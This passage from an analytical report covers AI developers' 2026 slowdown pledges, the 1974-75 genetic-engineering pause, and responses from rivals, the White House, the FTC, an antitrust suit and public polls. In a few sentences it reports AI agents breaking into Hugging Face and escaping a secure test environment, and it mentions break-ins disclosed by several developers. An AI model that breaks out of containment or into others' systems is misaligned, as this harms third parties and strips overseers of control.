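| Anthropic: employee-like access for evaluators (September) | Alone | METR, within redaction rules | Six METR staff inside; findings published, with most of the key evidence redacted |
| OpenAI: pause development at the "Critical" level | Alone | Mostly OpenAI | Two-week training pause; largest run held until 28 August; Astra released in September |
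| OpenAI: employee-like access for evaluators (September) | Alone | Four assessors, each with a set task | Pilots announced in November, with less access than Altman promised |
| Both: shared safety standards or limits on speed (September) | Only with other companies and governments | Auditors or public agencies, if anyone sets them up | No binding limit on speed |

The companies were better at keeping promises they could keep alone than conditional ones, though Anthropic dropped one promise of the first kind and OpenAI only partly kept another. In August, OpenAI also said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI had a fair reason, because the dangers were mostly theoretical when it wrote the document, but a company that can rewrite its own limits can loosen them as easily as tighten them.

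Meanwhile, the companies continued the work that had frightened them. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in mid-August, while its largest training run was on hold, according to Fortune (2026). Some teams had stopped holding office hours for colleagues with technical problems because agents provided much of that help. People still set the priorities, and they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. If research continues during a pause in training, the pause delays a company less than it seems to, because the next training run starts with better methods.

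Spending did not slow either. Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion on evaluation, or $200 million a year, while Clark had expected the industry to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on training infrastructure in 2026.

### The pause in genetic engineering, 1974–75

Scientists once stopped promising research because they were afraid of it. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

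In a letter published in July 1974, Berg and ten others, including several leaders of the field, asked scientists everywhere to defer the experiments the group feared most. These were experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, or would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. Other work could continue. As far as anyone knows, laboratories around the world complied.

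About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. After three days of argument, they agreed to replace the pause with rules that required stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous, from ordinary laboratory care up to sealed rooms. They also proposed using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and they kept a few experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on these ideas in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

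Competition did not prevent this pause, although the biologists were rivals for discoveries and prizes. Other conditions made it easier:

- Few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public grants, so funders could punish anyone who broke the rules.
- The letter named particular experiments, and everyone could tell whether a planned experiment was one of them.
- The pause would last only until a meeting that the organisers were already planning.
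- A biologist who cheated could gain little, because the reward for a discovery comes from publishing it, and publication would have revealed the cheating.
- Researchers had a practical use for the time, which was to design precautions such as the weakened bacteria.

AI companies have some of these advantages. Only a few can train frontier models, and if Amodei is right about current models, those companies could now use the time a pause would give them. OpenAI's pause was also a little like the biologists' pause, since it covered particular training runs and ended when new precautions were in place. But it applied to only one company, which decided for itself when the precautions were good enough.

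The other conditions are mostly missing. Frontier developers get their money from investors and customers, who do not make it conditional on a pause. Dangerous training runs are hard to single out, because the same run improves a model's skill at both medicine and hacking. A company can also profit from progress it never publishes, by using a better model for its own research. Embedded evaluators might notice a hidden training run, which would partly make up for this, but only at companies that let them in.

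Even the biologists' pause did not cover everyone. Soviet scientists came to Asilomar while their government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that later used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons. Developers who doubt that an authoritarian government would keep an agreement therefore have a precedent. But a pause can be worth having without universal compliance, because this one gave the open laboratories time to make their own work safer.

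Berg thought money was the biggest difference between his time and later ones. He wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the scientists involved had worked at public institutions and could speak freely, and that a similar agreement would be much harder once many scientists worked for companies. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, fourteen months after Asilomar.

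## How governments, rivals and the public responded

Anthropic couldn't make anyone else slow down, so Amodei's proposals of 12 September 2026 depended on how others responded. Three rival AI leaders agreed the same day. President Trump called the danger a hoax two days later, and by the end of the week four of the companies' customers had sued. They had all heard much the same warnings, and their responses differed mostly because of what they stood to lose from a slowdown and what they already believed about AI.

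### Rivals for and against

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) names the three who agreed as Altman, Hassabis and Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI. None of them had to change his views much to agree. Musk had been warning about AI since 2014 and had said in July that his own efforts may have sped up the race. Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

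According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Altman expected progress to stay rapid but thought it should be slower than it could be. He thought monitoring and safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use) were well worth their significant costs. He added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". OpenAI had already borne some of these costs when it paused training that summer, so it had a commercial reason to want its competitors to bear them too.

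Agreeing also required little, because Amodei had not named a speed limit. Musk's support is the hardest to explain by self-interest, because SpaceXAI was behind the leaders, and a company that is behind usually has the most to lose from an agreement that keeps every company in its current position.

On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg rejected calls for an industry-wide slowdown. He wrote that developers already have a strong incentive to align their models, because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He also argued that companies face "significant liability" for harm, and that each one can and should choose a pace at which it can train safely. As an example, he said Meta had held back Muse, its AI agent, for several months to make it safer, without first asking its rivals to do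 the same (ABC News (2026), *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*).

That is a fair criticism of promises that depend on everyone else. But customers only punish faults they notice and are hurt by. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the victim was another company, and OpenAI's customers lost nothing. Liability is also limited by what the developer is worth. If an AI does $10 trillion of damage and its developer is worth $1 trillion, the developer can lose at most a tenth of the damage, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody left to sue.

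Zuckerberg did propose one limit, which was that companies should spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. This would suit Meta, which makes its money from serving billions of people, but it is also close to what many researchers worried about AI want.

On the same day, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, told a conference run by the software company Salesforce that a company should pause if it notices a product is unsafe, and that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one, but OpenAI's costly new monitoring is a counterexample to that claim. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so a slowdown could cost it a lot of money.

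Amodei told the same conference that customers were getting perhaps 5% or 10% of the possible value from existing AI. If he is right, businesses could keep gaining from AI for years even if the models stopped improving. But the figure is his guess, and his company sells those models.

Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI division, defended the calls for caution as responsible and not self-interested. In a television interview on 18 September, three days after Zuckerberg had rejected the proposal, Suleyman listed him among the leaders who had come to share this view. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that Microsoft had not publicly accepted the proposal either.

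### The antitrust suit

On the day of Suleyman's interview, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as users in Florida and California. They want to represent all paying US subscribers. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, so subscribers get less for their money.

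They rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against agreements that restrain trade. Plaintiffs in such cases usually look for secret emails or minutes of meetings. These plaintiffs had none, and according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they argue that the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They put it together like this:

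1. In July, senior employees of several developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which acknowledged the pressure on each company not to slow down alone.
2. Amodei's essay was the offer.
3. The replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis were the acceptance.
4. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", so he knew that there was a legal risk.
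5. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption, which the plaintiffs treat as evidence of intent.
6. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Much of this shows only that the men held the same opinion. A person can agree with an essay without promising to do anything, and Amodei's essay didn't say how much anyone should slow down. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes companies working together. The plaintiffs would still have to show that this cooperation included a limit on progress, since companies can discuss how to test a model without agreeing to delay it.

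The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Section 1 covers only agreements, and the distinction has an economic reason. If Anthropic alone slows down, dissatisfied customers can switch to ChatGPT, and the risk of losing them keeps Anthropic from slowing more than it needs to. Customers have no better alternative if all four companies slow down together. The plaintiffs call joint restraint a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability. Zuckerberg had given much the same reason for staying out, and Meta is not a defendant.

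Developers who want to pace AI development say that none of them can realistically slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, the players can escape only by agreeing with each other or by having someone else make the rules. The plaintiffs would let each company slow down on its own but would forbid the companies from agreeing to do so. The plaintiffs say someone else should make the rules, and they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption.

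A 1978 US Supreme Court decision suggests that AI companies would have trouble defending a joint slowdown as a safety measure. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering leads to dangerous buildings. The Court struck the rule down, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that the engineers couldn't defend their agreement by arguing that competition was harmful. AI companies would do better to argue that shared safety standards improve the product.

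The plaintiffs' fear that joint restraint can make people less safe also has a precedent. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting it.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, believed the developers' warnings about AI but concluded that they were the wrong people to act on them. He said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety.

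The plaintiffs want a jury trial, an order stopping the coordination, and triple damages. By early December the suit was less than three months old, and no court had tested its merits. Lawyers still disagreed about the underlying question in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law was enough or companies needed clearer guidance. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). For example, companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. A favourable answer would reassure them about the government, but it wouldn't stop private customers from suing.

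### The White House and Congress

The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would exempt the most powerful companies in history from the antitrust laws.

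Trump was more dismissive. On 14 September he called the risk to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to ABC News. He also asked why AI leaders would want regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". That is hard to reconcile with what David Sacks had said a year earlier, that Anthropic wanted regulation because it would hurt competitors. If strong rules would ruin the companies, they would be foolish to scheme for them. Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, blames the calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

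Trump and Sacks both had reasons to dislike a slowdown, whatever they thought of AI's dangers. Sacks is a venture capitalist. AI has driven much of America's recent economic growth, and Trump has made deals with technology firms that tie the economy more closely to their success.

Trump's tone softened during the autumn. On 19 September he said he would set up an AI task force, and on 4 October he named it the "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

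He had changed his description of the risk much more than his policy. An approaching election may have influenced the change, and so may events at OpenAI, which paused training for a second time in late September after its agents again escaped a secure test environment, as Fortune (2026) reported. The administration's actions had also never been quite as hostile as its language. A small federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was already testing some of the companies' models.

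Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had a more developed argument. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" and there would be "no day after tomorrow" (ChinaTechNews.com 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*).

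This is the argument for taking part, applied to countries instead of companies, and it also ignores how much racing adds to the danger. If losing to China and losing control of AI would be equally disastrous, a government has to compare how likely each is and how much extra speed changes those odds. Bessent considered only losing to China. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, he was describing maximum enmity, where the leader has the least room for safety precautions.

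He doesn't seem to have meant it so absolutely. A week later he told Axios that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. In November, before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he described a new dialogue on superintelligence in which the two countries would share testing methods and set up a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). These steps don't slow AI development, but a government that cared only about winning would have little reason to share its testing methods with its rival.

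### The Federal Trade Commission

While the president was calling the risk a hoax, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating whether two developers had handled it properly. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

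The FTC's investigation began in the summer, so it can't have been a response to Amodei's essay. The break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in July and August are a likelier cause, although the agency has not said so.

Warnings could still affect the outcome of the FTC's investigation. The FTC is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices, and a company deceives its customers if it tells them a product is safe while knowing otherwise. Every essay in which an executive describes what a model might do is evidence of what the company knew, and a developer that kept quiet would leave less of it. Anthropic said that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, so its public warnings may end up costing it money.

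### Beijing and the United Nations

China's government answered Amodei within two days. ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) linked to a report that Beijing had hit back at his "call to curb China's AI development". Amodei wanted authoritarian governments to join a slowdown that everyone could verify, but he also wanted democracies to deny them advanced chips so that they would fall behind. The two requests are hard to combine, and a Chinese official could reasonably see the slowdown as a way to make China fall behind.

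Beijing's reply therefore doesn't show that China would refuse an even-handed agreement. The planned dialogue in Shenzhen is weak evidence that it might accept one, because the two governments would meet as equals. But the dialogue covers only testing and alerts, which wouldn't slow either side down.

At a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September, held during the General Assembly in New York, Altman and Amodei urged world leaders to work together on governing AI and warned that the technology could outpace people's ability to control it (Compton and Lachter (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*). Most UN members had good reason to listen, because they have no frontier developer of their own and would share in any catastrophe despite having little say in the race to build AI. But the United States and China, where nearly all the frontier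 developers are, can each veto any binding Council resolution.

### What the public thinks

Americans were worried about AI well before the warnings of 2026. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked about it in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Gallup ran similar polls with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, and with Bentley University. The table paraphrases the questions Pew and Gallup asked US adults.

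| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% both equally |
| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 | Do you worry more that the government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 | How confident are you that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly? | 59% had little or no confidence |
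| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes |
| Gallup, May 2025 | 3,007 | How much do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly? | 31% some or a lot, up from 21% in 2023 |

The wording matters as much here as in the surveys of researchers. Gallup's question about rules mentioned that they could slow development, which makes the 80% support more impressive. But it also paired AI safety with data security, so someone who only wanted to protect their bank details could have said yes. None of these questions mentioned extinction.

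People who worry about AI also don't necessarily share its builders' fears. In the June 2025 poll, 57% of respondents rated AI's risks to society as high. When Pew asked them why, the most common answer was that AI would weaken people's skills and their connections with one another. The public seems to expect less of AI than developers do, which would explain the difference. In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and the general public whether AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Among staff who responded, 91% said yes, compared with 39% of US adults (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). Someone who doubts that AI will be capable of such a discovery is unlikely to worry about it taking control of the world, but might well worry about losing a job.

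### The midterms

In the November 2026 elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Voters can see all of these effects for themselves. State legislators had already begun to restrict data centres at a record pace after years of offering them tax breaks. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro ordered data centre developers seeking state permits to make binding promises about energy costs and the environment.

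The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Political groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that support AI safety did well. These results are weak evidence of what voters want, because the groups choose which candidates to back, and whichever side backed more Democrats would tend to do better in a landslide. Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature. WilmerHale expected hearings and subpoenas when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

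### Whether warnings made developers more credible

Little evidence suggests that the warnings of 2026 persuaded anyone powerful who was not already worried. Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with Amodei, but each had said similar things years before. Zuckerberg and Huang had long been optimists and remained so. Trump changed his position somewhat, though probably not because he had come to trust Amodei.

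People can believe AI is dangerous without trusting those who warn about it. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023 and has stayed close to that. Both of the 2023 statements came out during those eight months, so the warnings may have persuaded people. But ChatGPT also became famous in that period, and trying it may have worried people more than anything an executive said.

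Developers' frank warnings about AI do not seem to have earned them much public trust. After years of hearing these warnings, most Americans still doubt that companies will develop AI responsibly, and the AI experts Pew surveyed were nearly as doubtful, at 55%. Gallup found that trust rose from 21% to 31%, but it asked about businesses in general, including those that only use AI, such as a bank with a chatbot.

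All these measures of trust predate the break-ins and the calls for a slowdown in 2026. In a survey experiment, researchers could show half the respondents a chief executive's warning and the other half an ordinary product announcement, then ask both groups how much they trust the company and whether they want it regulated. Trust and support for regulation might well move in opposite directions, as with Rowley, who believes the warnings and is suing the people who gave them.
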